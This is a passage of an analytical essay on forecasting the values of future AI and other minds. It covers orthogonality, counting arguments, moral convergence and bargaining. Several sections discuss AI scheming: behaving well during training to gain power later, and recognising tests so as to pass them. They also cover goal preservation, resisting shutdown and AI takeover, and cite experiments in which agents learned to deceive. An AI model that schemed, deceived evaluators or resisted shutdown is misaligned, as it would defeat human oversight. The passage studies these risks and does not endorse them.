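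The proof is valid, but few people would call a change of favourite number a new kind of mind. The proof also works for any starting mind, so there are infinitely many possible minds that love humans, one for each favourite number, and infinitely many that don't. We therefore can't infer how common any set of values is from the number of possible minds alone.

Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the size of the space of possible minds. If we consider only minds whose design takes a trillion bits or less to write down, a claim about all of them has about 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has the same number of chances to be true. It is therefore much easier to be right that some possible mind has a property than that all of them do. There is presumably a possible mind that wants only to recite a telephone directory, but this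 doesn't make it any more likely that someone will build it.

A false claim about all minds can still be a good basis for a forecast. Suppose each design has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a rule. The chance that ten million designs all obey it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the claim that they all do is almost certainly false. Yet a prediction that one design picked at random will obey the rule has a 99.9999% chance of being right. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* accepts that most minds may share some property, and adds that if we dislike the property, we may be able to find a special design without it. Rare exceptions can therefore matter a great deal if someone has a reason to build one.

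### The forecast of Yudkowsky and Soares

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

Their case uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In the 2012 version that *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* quotes, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. *Orthogonality*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It*, defends the thesis with the example of someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person wouldn't give up just because cubes are boring, and would use all their intelligence to make more. A machine could do the same calculations and act on them directly,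 without needing the money or any other reason. It might know exactly what humans consider right, and do very well in an ethics exam, without that knowledge affecting what it did.

The same page has a dialogue between two birds whose species thinks a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. One bird suggests that very rich aliens would surely spend a tiny part of their wealth on correct nests. The other replies that the aliens wouldn't care about correct nests at all, even as a low priority, and that if they wanted to add new goals, they would add ones that served the purposes they already had.

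This reply also applies to the hope that a machine with a whole galaxy to use would leave the Earth alone because it would give up so little by doing so. But the reply works only if the machine's concern for people is zero or close to it. Machines that learn from human writing might acquire at least slight concern, and that could be enough if sparing people took few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic even about this. The bird who speaks for them thinks that love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species but is less hopeful about machines.

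Many different final goals would lead an agent to seek the same things along the way. A machine whose goal is to make titanium cubes needs energy and factories, and so does one whose goal is to cure diseases. Either would achieve less of its goal if someone switched it off or gave it a new one. Steve Omohundro, as Yampolskiy summarizes him, expects superintelligent machines to improve themselves, behave rationally, preserve their goals, avoid counterfeit success, acquire resources, use them efficiently and protect themselves. An AI could therefore take what humans need to live without being hostile to them. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI most likely "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end".

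Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training does not give an AI exactly the goals its developers want. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside the network so that it scores better on training examples. They don't write goals into it directly, and networks with different goals could get the same score. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, where natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, yet people invented contraception. They think the preferences that gradient descent instils most easily are "complex, weird, and unintended". This claim is separate from the orthogonality thesis, which does not cover which goals are easy to instil.

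On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares limits the forecast to AI built with anything like today's methods and understanding. If governments banned superhuman AI for a century, or researchers learned to specify goals exactly, the forecast would be untested. Yudkowsky and Soares say they did not mean the book's title to express complete certainty.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that the book doesn't state its premises clearly or offer a theory that data could refute. This is a fair complaint about the takeover itself, since by the time anyone observed it, it would be too late to do much with the evidence. But researchers can test the claim that training produces unintended preferences on models that exist now.

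Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a more specific objection to the comparison with evolution. What animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, and natural selection only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits in the next generation. AI training instead adjusts the same network repeatedly and keeps the results. Pope's argument is about how AI systems gain abilities, but it also weakens the comparison for goals. Developers who see a network do something they dislike can train it not to, whereas natural selection can act only through who has more offspring.

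### Why a space of minds gives no probabilities

The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish how likely an AI is to have any particular goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* says that the space of possible designs includes both AI systems that make paperclips and AI systems that are nice, and that this doesn't show which of them researchers would want to build. *The Obliqueness Thesis* notes that some pairings of intelligence and goal may be much more likely than others, even if all are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises the concern that people who write about AI risk defend the claim that hostile AI is possible, then proceed as if they had shown that it is likely.

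To get probabilities we need a measure, which is a rule that assigns each part of the space a share of the total probability. The total has to be 1, so the rule can't give each of Yampolskiy's infinitely many minds the same probability. If that probability were above zero, the total would be infinite, and if it were zero, the total would be zero.

A finite list of goals avoids this problem, but the answer then depends on how we write the list. Suppose we know nothing about a future AI and want the probability that it will share human values. If the list contains "shares human values" and "does not share human values", an even split gives 1/2. If it contains 1,000 goals and only one of them is "what humans value", an even split gives 1/1,000. Since humans disagree about values, we might replace that one entry with 200 entries for different human traditions. The list then has 1,199 entries,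 and the probability of getting some human tradition is about 1/6, although we have learned nothing about AI.

We could instead give more weight to goals that take less information to describe, so that a goal n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit goal is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as a 20-bit goal. This seems less arbitrary than a list. But 1,024 different 20-bit goals are together as likely as one 10-bit goal, so we still have to know how many complicated goals there are. The lengths also depend on the language used to describe the goals. Suppose "make titanium cubes" takes 20 bits in two languages, while "do what humans value" takes 10 bits in one and 30 in the other. Human values are then 1,024 times as likely as cubes in the first language, but only 1/1,024 as likely in the second.

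*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle in geometry. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle. Someone randomly draws a chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose both ends of the chord at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
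- If we choose a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. The midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle that has half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area.

All of these calculations are correct. The question has no answer until we know how someone will draw the chord. Similarly, we can't say how likely a mind is to have a particular goal without knowing how someone will make it.

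In the discussion of the post, a commenter objected that the choice of measure hardly matters, because almost any measure gives friendly goals a tiny share unless somebody deliberately builds human values into it. The post's author replied that the commenter was counting measures instead of goals, which has the same fault. The author expects that only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs. Yet evolution on Earth has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful for moving around on land.

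The author accepts that counting can be weak evidence when we have nothing better, and says that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces machines that don't kill us. The commenter therefore still has a reasonable point, that it would be a remarkable coincidence for an AI to want what humans want if people had no influence over its goals and it had learned nothing from them. The argument is much weaker once people do have influence, because we can't use it to work out how much they have.

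### Belrose and Pope on counting arguments

The best-known criticism of counting arguments is Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They dispute an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later and pursue its own aims. In the version they take from a report by Joe Carlsmith, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now, while an AI that gets high scores without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

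Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument about arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of these problems, and it learned to add. Almost all the assignments that get those 992 right are wrong nearly everywhere else, so if training had picked one at random, the network would almost certainly have gotten nearly all new problems wrong. Larger networks also usually do better on new problems, though by the same reasoning they should do worse, because they can represent more wrong answers.

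Networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training by gradient descent from the same starting material avoided these solutions and produced a network that scored 98.5%.

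Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because manufacturers make each face equally likely to land up. If we applied it instead to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to stop on their corners.

Several commenters in the discussion accept that gradient descent does not choose answers at random, but say that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of input-output tables, because many different programs can do the same job. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long. If a rule for addition takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs add correctly. If memorising the training answers takes 600 bits, only 400 are free, so 2⁴⁰⁰ programs memorise them. The programs that add outnumber the ones that memorise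 by 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will learn to add, which they do.

This reply defends the counting argument by turning it into a preference for simplicity, so it matters whether the goals people want are simple. One defender of the argument says that "helpfulness" is only one goal among many, and that a program could use whatever random bits happened to be there as its goal instead of specifying one. Any such goal would fit the training data, as long as the AI understood that good behaviour would help it later. But Belrose and Pope doubt that an AI would have a separate place for a goal, and they point out that calling something "simple" explains nothing unless we know what is simple for a neural network.

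A 2023 video-game experiment gives some support to both sides. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right and ignored the coin when they moved it, a clear case of training that produced the wrong aim. But putting the coin in random places in about 2% of training games was enough to fix the problem, even though an enormous number of strange rules would still have fitted all the training games. The AI could not have schemed, however, because it had no awareness that it was in training.

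Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument. It holds only that there seem to be lots of ways for an AI to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason not to. Belrose and Pope reply that people could have made the same argument about neural networks memorising their training data, and would have been wrong. But being wrong once doesn't make a method useless. If all we know about Bob is that he ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and one Indian one, we should expect him to have eaten Chinese food. If we then learn that he loves Indian food, we should drop that guess, but it was reasonable given what we knew.

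### Goals, habits and frogs

Belrose and Pope also question whether AI systems will have goals in the required sense. In their view, a network learns many habits, each triggered by particular situations, and people then describe some of those habits as a goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. In a pond where nearly every small black dot is a fly, natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at black dots. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which of the two the frog is after. Belrose and Pope think there need not be, and that selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

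A forecast about AI successors is mainly about situations that were unlikely during training. We can ask whether a frog in a laboratory full of black pellets will eat them, even if we haven't decided what it "really" wants. We can likewise ask what AI systems would do if they ran every factory and no human could overrule them. Even if their behaviour came from a bundle of habits, those habits would affect how they used the factories.

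Another of their examples supports a weaker version of the view they oppose. They imagine a system in a hospital that produces many plans for an operation and picks the one it estimates is least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Even if the system has an enormous number of plans to choose from, they expect it to pick something like an instruction to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers. This is a good reason to doubt that strong optimisation inside a system always produces a cunning plan for taking power. But nobody at the hospital wanted a clean room with no surgery, so the system still does something nobody chose.

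Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their rebuttal of the counting argument can't justify so low a figure, because scheming could still happen even if that argument for it fails. They also offer some direct evidence against scheming. They say that it needs long chains of reasoning, which would be hard for networks that behave like collections of shallow ones. Networks also tend to learn functions that change little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. Finally, they note that the part of the brain that handles language doesn't secretly pursue aims of its own.

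None of this seems strong enough to justify the 0.1% figure. AI systems can now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can reason at length even if each pass through the network is shallow. And humans scheme quite often, even if the language areas of their brains don't. Scheming is also only one way an AI could end up with values nobody chose. It could openly acquire aims that its developers hadn't planned, and the developers might keep it because it made money.

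### Minds that can be reached from Earth

The forecast depends only on the minds that someone or something on Earth will actually make. For now, the makers are mostly companies, which train networks to predict human-written text, train them further on examples and ratings of good behaviour, and keep the versions that customers use. These steps exclude nearly all the possible minds on Yudkowsky's map. For example, every commercial chatbot can hold a conversation in English, which almost no random program can do.

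A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* invented some figures to show how much training could change the chance that an AI is friendly. The chance might be 1 in 10^9,999 for a random network with superhuman intelligence, about 20% for one that started from a model trained on human data, and 50% after further training. The commenter said these were the first numbers that came to mind, so we can't use them as estimates. But they illustrate how someone can believe that friendly minds are vanishingly rare and still think a friendly successor is as likely as not.

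Each stage of this process also has its own bias. Human writing describes kindness and kept promises as well as fraud and revenge, and a network that predicts text has to learn about all of them. Companies can reward only the behaviour they see. Users may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, so competition may produce flattering chatbots even if no company set out to build one. The resulting values would be neither random nor planned. Such values seem a more plausible outcome of present methods than titanium cubes, though they could still be very bad for humans.

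Testing can remove many unwanted goals, even when they greatly outnumber the intended one, but only if they lead to different behaviour in tests. Suppose there are 1,000 unintended goals, each initially as likely as the intended one. An AI with the intended goal passes every test, while an AI with any of the others has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each test. If an AI passes three tests, the odds that it has an unintended goal are 1,000 × 0.1³ to 1, or even. If it passes six, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the intended goal.

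Suppose that an AI with any one of 10 of those 1,000 goals would recognise a test and behave perfectly until it was over. No number of tests could then raise the probability of the intended goal above 1/11. The initial count still matters for these 10 goals, but we can't learn by counting whether there are 10 of them, none, or a million. Belrose and Pope disagree with their critics over roughly this point. Methods that read an AI's intentions from its internal computations might settle the disagreement, and would amount to a different kind of test.

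Companies today can't build every kind of mind that could eventually exist. Earlier AI systems may design later ones, with little human writing in their training and no human customers. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that agents which compete and improve themselves will tend to value intelligence itself, rather than human morality or a goal like making paperclips. This selection would happen after AI systems take over, and it could replace whatever values the first of them had. A forecast for the year one million therefore has to cover whether the first successors could preserve their values, which is the same problem that a permanent human order would face.

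### Trained models in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 experiments on value dynamics and deception give some support to the claim that training doesn't fix values precisely. The random seed could change the result in the value dynamics experiments, and agents in the deception experiments learned to deceive without being told they could. *If Anyone Builds It* also cites "AI-induced psychosis", in which chatbots seem to worsen users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as an example of the difference between understanding what is good for someone and caring about it.

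There is also evidence that developers have a good deal of control. In the value dynamics project, a new judge reversed an unwanted trend. The chatbots may simply have learned to agree with people, a habit that developers could train out once they noticed it. These results count against the view that training reliably produces exactly the intended values, but they don't show that the errors are too large or too well hidden to correct.

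The two experiments are much weaker evidence about distant successors. The models in them were not running companies or governments, and humans could retrain them at any time, whereas the forecast is about what AI systems do when nobody can retrain them. Good behaviour in today's models is hard to interpret for the same reason. If an AI with the intended values would pass a test 99% of the time and a skilled schemer would pass it 98% of the time, a pass hardly changes the odds between them. Bad behaviour is more informative about current training methods, but developers may change those methods in response. Even a complete account of one model's values in 2026 would leave open what later successors will value after redesigning themselves many times.

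### Predictions that hold for most minds

We can predict some things about future minds without knowing what they will value. Yampolskiy notes that a mind with unlimited computing power could solve any problem by trying every possible answer, but that real minds have to use shortcuts and accept solutions that are good enough. Erasing a bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules or so, so a mind that used the Sun's entire output could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. If each attempt erased just one bit, trying every possible 256-bit password would still take more than 10²² years, far longer than any star will shine. Colder computers would do better, and some designs could avoid erasing most bits, but we can still be fairly confident that even the most powerful minds will sometimes make mistakes.

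No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy. A mind or government that extended across it would have to let its distant parts make most decisions themselves, or else decide things extremely slowly. This is true whatever its goals or form of government, and it affects how many independent powers there can be in practice.

Every mind needs some energy and matter to run on, but it is less certain that every mind will want more. Yampolskiy mentions minds that have no final goals, and others whose goals change at random. An AI might want to finish one small task and then switch itself off. When people say that "most goals" favour gaining resources, we can again ask how they are measuring "most". Companies also have a reason to build the exceptions, because customers want machines that stop when told to.

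The prediction is safer if it covers only the minds that control most of the resources within reach of Earth in a million years. A mind that never wanted much could be among them if someone gave it its resources, but most of the others will probably have gathered or defended theirs. We can therefore predict with some confidence that such minds will use a lot of energy, but we have very little idea what they will use it for.

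## The view that reflection will bring values together

If every mind came to want the same things after enough thought, it would matter much less which minds gained power first. People, brain emulations and AI systems might start with very different goals and still agree after a million years of study and argument. We could then hope to predict what powerful minds would use their energy for, even without knowing who built them.

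### Becoming alike and becoming good

*Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft, distinguishes several hypotheses. The convergence hypothesis is that a wide variety of civilisations would end up with roughly the same beliefs and preferences if they avoided early disasters and had enough time. The moral convergence hypothesis is that they would end up with roughly the correct preferences. The "power convergence" hypothesis is that they would instead come to pursue something that has little to do with what is correct, such as economic power or a large population.

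People with opposed values can agree on whether a forecast came true if the forecast is that minds will become alike, but not if it is that minds will become good. If every powerful mind in the year 10,000 wanted to fill the galaxy with music, Carla and Dev could agree that values had converged, even if only Carla liked the result.

A forecast that values will converge still needs a way to measure convergence, because minds can all praise "freedom" and "happiness" and want very different things. We could offer each powerful mind the same thousand choices between two ways of using a star system, and say that values have converged if every pair of minds makes the same choice at least 95% of the time. A looser test, such as whether they all forbid torture, is easier to pass but less useful for predicting what they will do.

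Minds could pass either test without any reflection. A permanent order might have silenced everyone who disagreed, or competition might have left only one kind of mind. The view in this section is that minds would come to agree because of what they learned and thought, even if nobody forced them to.

### Three routes to agreement

Assadi describes three ways people's unselfish preferences could come together. The simplest is that they mostly agree already. A socialist and a conservative may argue about taxes because they disagree about what taxes do to jobs and poverty, and better social science could end the argument. This route assumes that minds share basic aims and change which policies they support when the evidence changes. That may be roughly true of people who all want their families to be healthy and safe. Better evidence would not bring a machine that wants titanium cubes into agreement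 with people who want hospitals, because they could share every factual belief and still want to use the titanium differently.

Another possibility is that moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and that minds will discover them as they discover facts about physics. This would bring values together only if minds can detect the facts and knowing them changes what minds want. In the draft's account of how this might happen, anyone who had certain experiences would see that they were good, and anyone who wanted to do the right thing would conclude that there should be more of them. Minds with different starting values would then agree if they tried a wide enough range of experiences. The draft's writer favours this theory but expects to be "almost certainly wrong" about it.

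The remaining route to agreement doesn't require moral facts. People might agree if each worked out what they would want after correcting their mistakes and thinking everything through, which philosophers call idealising their preferences. This assumes that the result depends very little on where a mind starts or how it chooses to reflect. Suppose Carla and Dev both believe that lying is always wrong and that one should always save an innocent life if one can. They then imagine a murderer asking where his intended victim is hiding. Carla gives up the rule against lying, and Dev gives up the rule about saving lives. Neither has made a factual or logical mistake, but reflection has led them to disagree.

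*Should we expect moral convergence?* points out that a universal standard for reflection would be just as mysterious as a moral fact. Someone who rejects moral facts therefore has little reason to believe that there is a single correct way to reflect and that Carla or Dev has departed from it.

All three routes need something that pulls minds together, even if only weakly. Suppose values could be placed along a line, and each round of reflection moved a mind one step left or right at random. Two minds that started together would typically be about 14 steps apart after 100 rounds and 141 steps apart after 10,000. If each round also moved every mind 1% of the way towards a common point, two minds would typically end up about 10 steps apart, no matter how far apart they started or how long they continued. Over millions of years, even a slight pull could therefore produce rough agreement. People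 disagree about whether such a pull exists and whether minds would let it change their values.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible. As with rare kinds of mind, this narrowness alone doesn't make such a future unlikely, because people may aim for it, as engineers aim to build aeroplanes. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will aim for it.

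They think present agreement is weak evidence that reflection will bring values together. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want would both cure diseases today. With far more advanced technology, the first might turn people into beings that feel constant bliss and want almost nothing, which the second might consider a disaster. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

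MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against convergence applies whether or not moral facts exist. If they do exist, they would probably strike most people as strange or even alien, and people might learn them and not care. If learning them would make people care, some might avoid learning them, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If there are no moral facts, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason for different people to end up with the same values. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would be extremely unlikely to agree on which experiences were best, because the range of possible experiences is vast and includes many that nobody has ever had.

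This is a strong argument against exact agreement, but a weaker one against rough agreement. Exact agreement matters to MacAskill and Moorhouse because they think small differences in values could lose most of the future's potential value. If two civilisations filled their galaxies with different kinds of pleasure, each might regard the other's as nearly worthless, but a prediction made today that both would pursue pleasure would still have been remarkably good.

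AI advisers could help people reflect. Bostrom suggests that human brains may be so unsuited to philosophy that even our best philosophers can barely do it. Superintelligent AI might do much better, but people would still have to want its advice about their values. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask how to achieve their aims rather than whether to change them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present for a partner. This person may suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer think their partner deserved special treatment, but they might well buy the present anyway.

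Many people think humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this less likely than either convergence among very different minds or almost no convergence. Shared human preferences seem too vague to settle which exotic experiences are best, so if humans do agree, it is probably because something outside them brings their values together, and it might do the same for other minds. If AI systems trained in very different ways came to share values without any pressure to do so, this would therefore be some evidence that humans would too. The argument applies only to precise values, however, and a common biology might be enough for rougher agreement.

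### Would a good enough society become a near-best one?

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) interprets this to mean, for example, that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve 90%. The idea resembles a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape.

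In an extreme version of the idea, almost all civilisations that survive end up much the same. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. Competition wouldn't constrain him, so society would depend mainly on what he wanted. He might learn what is good and not care. If he knew that moral arguments would change his mind, he could arrange never to hear them. The paper also describes decision-makers who irreversibly commit their resources to their present aims. A weak pull towards agreement would have no effect on those resources, even if it lasted a million years.

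A better argument for the idea starts from wealth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each unit of y adds about the same amount. For example, if U = ln(x) + 0.001y, another unit spent on herself adds 1/x, which is more than 0.001 until x reaches 1,000. With 1,000 units or fewer, she spends everything on herself. With a million, she still spends only 1,000 on herself and gives the other 999,000 to good causes. Technology may make future people enormously rich, so even a slight concern for others could determine how they use nearly all their resources.

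*Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that most resources may go to goals people don't tire of, but replies that these goals needn't be moral. Some people may want to live for as long as possible, or collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Many may want to be the richest person alive, and together they could use up any amount of wealth trying. Those who do spend their fortunes on what they think is right might build endless temples to different gods.

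The amount that billionaires give away today lends the argument little support. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion. At a 5% return, this yields $800 billion a year, of which billionaires give away about $50 billion, or 6%. Some may be saving to give more later, and none is nearly as rich as the argument requires. But even if their successors gave away 99%, we would know only that they cared about something besides themselves, not that they all cared about the same thing.

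### Bargaining instead of agreeing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future. He and Moorhouse think the most likely way to reach such a future is for some people to aim at what is good and bargain with everyone else.

Suppose two groups each own half of every galaxy in a set of 100 that includes the Milky Way. One cares only about the Milky Way, and the other wants as much space as possible anywhere, so each starts with half of what it wants. If the first group swaps its share of the other 99 galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way, it gets everything it wants and the second group gets 99%, although neither has changed its values.

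Trade can also help groups that want the same resources, if one use satisfies both. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create beings that are both blissful and wise. But similar values sometimes make a bargain harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but have different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie may find it easier to make a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods.

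The hardest case is when two groups each want as much as possible of different things. Neither has much to offer the other, so the outcome depends mainly on what each owned at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if 1% of people had altruistic goals, they might make up about 10% of those who want ever more resources. Altruists would then still be a small minority of those competing for distant galaxies.

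Bargaining also has dangers. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her, and he may be worse off than if she had never existed. A few people might hold all the power, leaving nobody to bargain for most values. A majority might also ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make agreements much easier to find and enforce, but they think it's unclear whether everyone would accept laws against threats.

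MacAskill once thought that the future, if we survive, would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. The arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%. These figures are averages, not probabilities that values will converge, and very different forecasts can produce the same average. An average of 8% could mean an 8% chance that everyone agrees on the best values and a 92% chance of a worthless future. It could also mean that a minority with the best values is certain to control 8% of the galaxies forever while everyone else wastes theirs.

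### Buhler on moral truth

Buhler (2023), in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, argues that we can't assume powerful civilisations will do what is objectively right. His argument is only about what to expect. He has some sympathy for moral realism and doesn't deny that we should act on moral truth if we find it.

Buhler lists seven conditions a civilisation has to meet. Among other things, it must find something it recognises as a moral truth, accept it even if it is highly counterintuitive, be right about it, act on it without practical mistakes, and stick to it forever. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all seven holding would be about 21%. Buhler also expects values that favour expansion to win out, and he sees no particular reason why those should be the true ones.

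The strongest reply is that the conditions may have a common cause. Minds that wanted to know the truth about everything would look for moral facts too, and the intelligence they needed to settle other galaxies would also help them find, check and apply those facts. A civilisation that met one condition would then probably meet the others, so multiplying the separate chances would give too low a figure. Buhler conceded in the discussion of his post that this was plausible for the five conditions above.

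Yet a mind can want to know the truth without wanting to act on it, like the cube-making machine that does well in an ethics exam. The reply therefore works best if nobody can fully understand that something is good without wanting it at least a little, which would make moral facts unlike other facts. Philosophers call this kind of view internalism and disagree about whether it is true. Even if it is true, the minds would have to be willing to learn the moral facts, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all of them would be.

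A reader of Buhler's post objected that moral truth could influence a civilisation that didn't follow it perfectly. People often fail to live up to what they believe is right, but their beliefs sometimes change what they do. A civilisation that followed the moral truth for ten thousand years and then abandoned it would fail the last of Buhler's conditions, although the truth would have made a great difference in the meantime. His conditions are good reasons to doubt that civilisations will follow moral truth perfectly and forever, but they don't show that it would make no difference.

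Even if the reply to Buhler succeeds, it may not help a forecaster much. It would let us predict that powerful minds will agree, but we would have to know the moral truth ourselves to predict what they will agree on.

### Moral change in history

Moral views have become more alike in some ways over the last few centuries. Almost every government now condemns slavery, and most undemocratic governments claim to be democratic. According to the World Values Survey, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, societies tend to become more secular as they industrialise, and to value self-expression more as they move to a knowledge economy.

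Whether this supports the forecast depends on how the changes spread. *Should we expect moral convergence?* notes that past agreement is good evidence for future agreement if it came from causes that many societies shared but that acted on each independently. It is much weaker evidence if societies influenced one another. Suppose that a value has a 90% chance of appearing in any society if reflection favours it and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If 20 isolated societies all adopt it, the odds that reflection favours it rise by a factor of about 127,000 (1.8²⁰). If one society adopts it and the other 19 copy, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.8. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s.

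The clearest cases of people reaching the same values independently are old. Confucius in China and, about five centuries later, the Jewish sage Hillel both taught people not to do to others what they would hate done to themselves, and there is no sign that one teaching influenced the other. Groups that follow such a rule cooperate more easily, so it may have spread because it was useful. The Americas had almost no contact with the rest of the world for more than ten thousand years before 1492, yet kings, slavery and human sacrifice existed on both sides of the Atlantic. This suggests that similar circumstances can produce similar institutions, but few people today would say those societies had reasoned their way to the right answer.

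Many of the later changes spread by force or pressure. Conquerors converted whole populations to their religions. Britain pressed other countries to abolish the slave trade and slavery. Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely. A belief that began under pressure may be sincere a few generations later, so we can't identify imposed values by checking whether people sincerely hold them.

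Imitation is even harder to interpret. People may copy a neighbour's values to make trade easier, or because they have heard the neighbour's arguments and found them convincing. Only the second is evidence for reflection, but both produce the same pattern of spread from one country to the next. Reflection may still play a part when values spread through contact. The germ theory of disease, for example, spread from a few laboratories to the rest of the world largely because the evidence for it was good.

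Industrialisation may be a better test, since countries industrialised at different times. If values changed in each country soon after its own economy did, and changed little when only its neighbours' economies did, that would suggest a cause inside each country. But people in the countries that industrialised later also traded with the earlier ones, read their books and watched their films. Even a cause inside each country might be economic. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal values may have spread because societies that held them did better in an industrial economy, in which case the trend might not continue once human labour had no economic value. They also consider whether the whole trend was a single wave that could have gone differently. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people today might be looking back on a long convergence towards authoritarian values.

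Even where moral arguments changed people's minds, somebody usually had to press the case. Groups that suffered discrimination protested, went on strike and built movements until others listened. Chickens can't do any of this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future engineers could design digital minds that never complain about serving their owners. If reflection has depended on victims who could object, it may not bring people to agree about how to treat minds that can't.

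## The view that intelligence from Earth will end early

If intelligence from Earth ends early, its values can't converge and no order can become permanent. Arguments that it will end early often use words such as "doom", which can mean that humans lose control of their future, that humans die out, or that all intelligence from Earth ends.

Someone can consistently give these outcomes very different probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 40% chance that AI systems will take control by the year 3000, including a 15% chance that they do so and humans die out. She adds a 5% chance that a war or disease kills everyone before machines can maintain themselves, so she gives human extinction a 20% chance. If humans die and leave no working machines, she thinks there is a 40% chance that another species will eventually become as intelligent as we are. Assuming AI systems survive wherever they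 take over, the probability she gives to intelligence from Earth ending for good is therefore 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. She could honestly give 40%, 20% or 3% as her probability of "doom", depending on which outcome she took the word to mean.

A reader of *replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a forum post about alien civilisations, draws a similar distinction. An AI that turned the Earth into paperclips would be a disaster for humans, but it would probably spread to other stars. Intelligence from Earth would end early only if something killed everyone and left no machines able to carry on.

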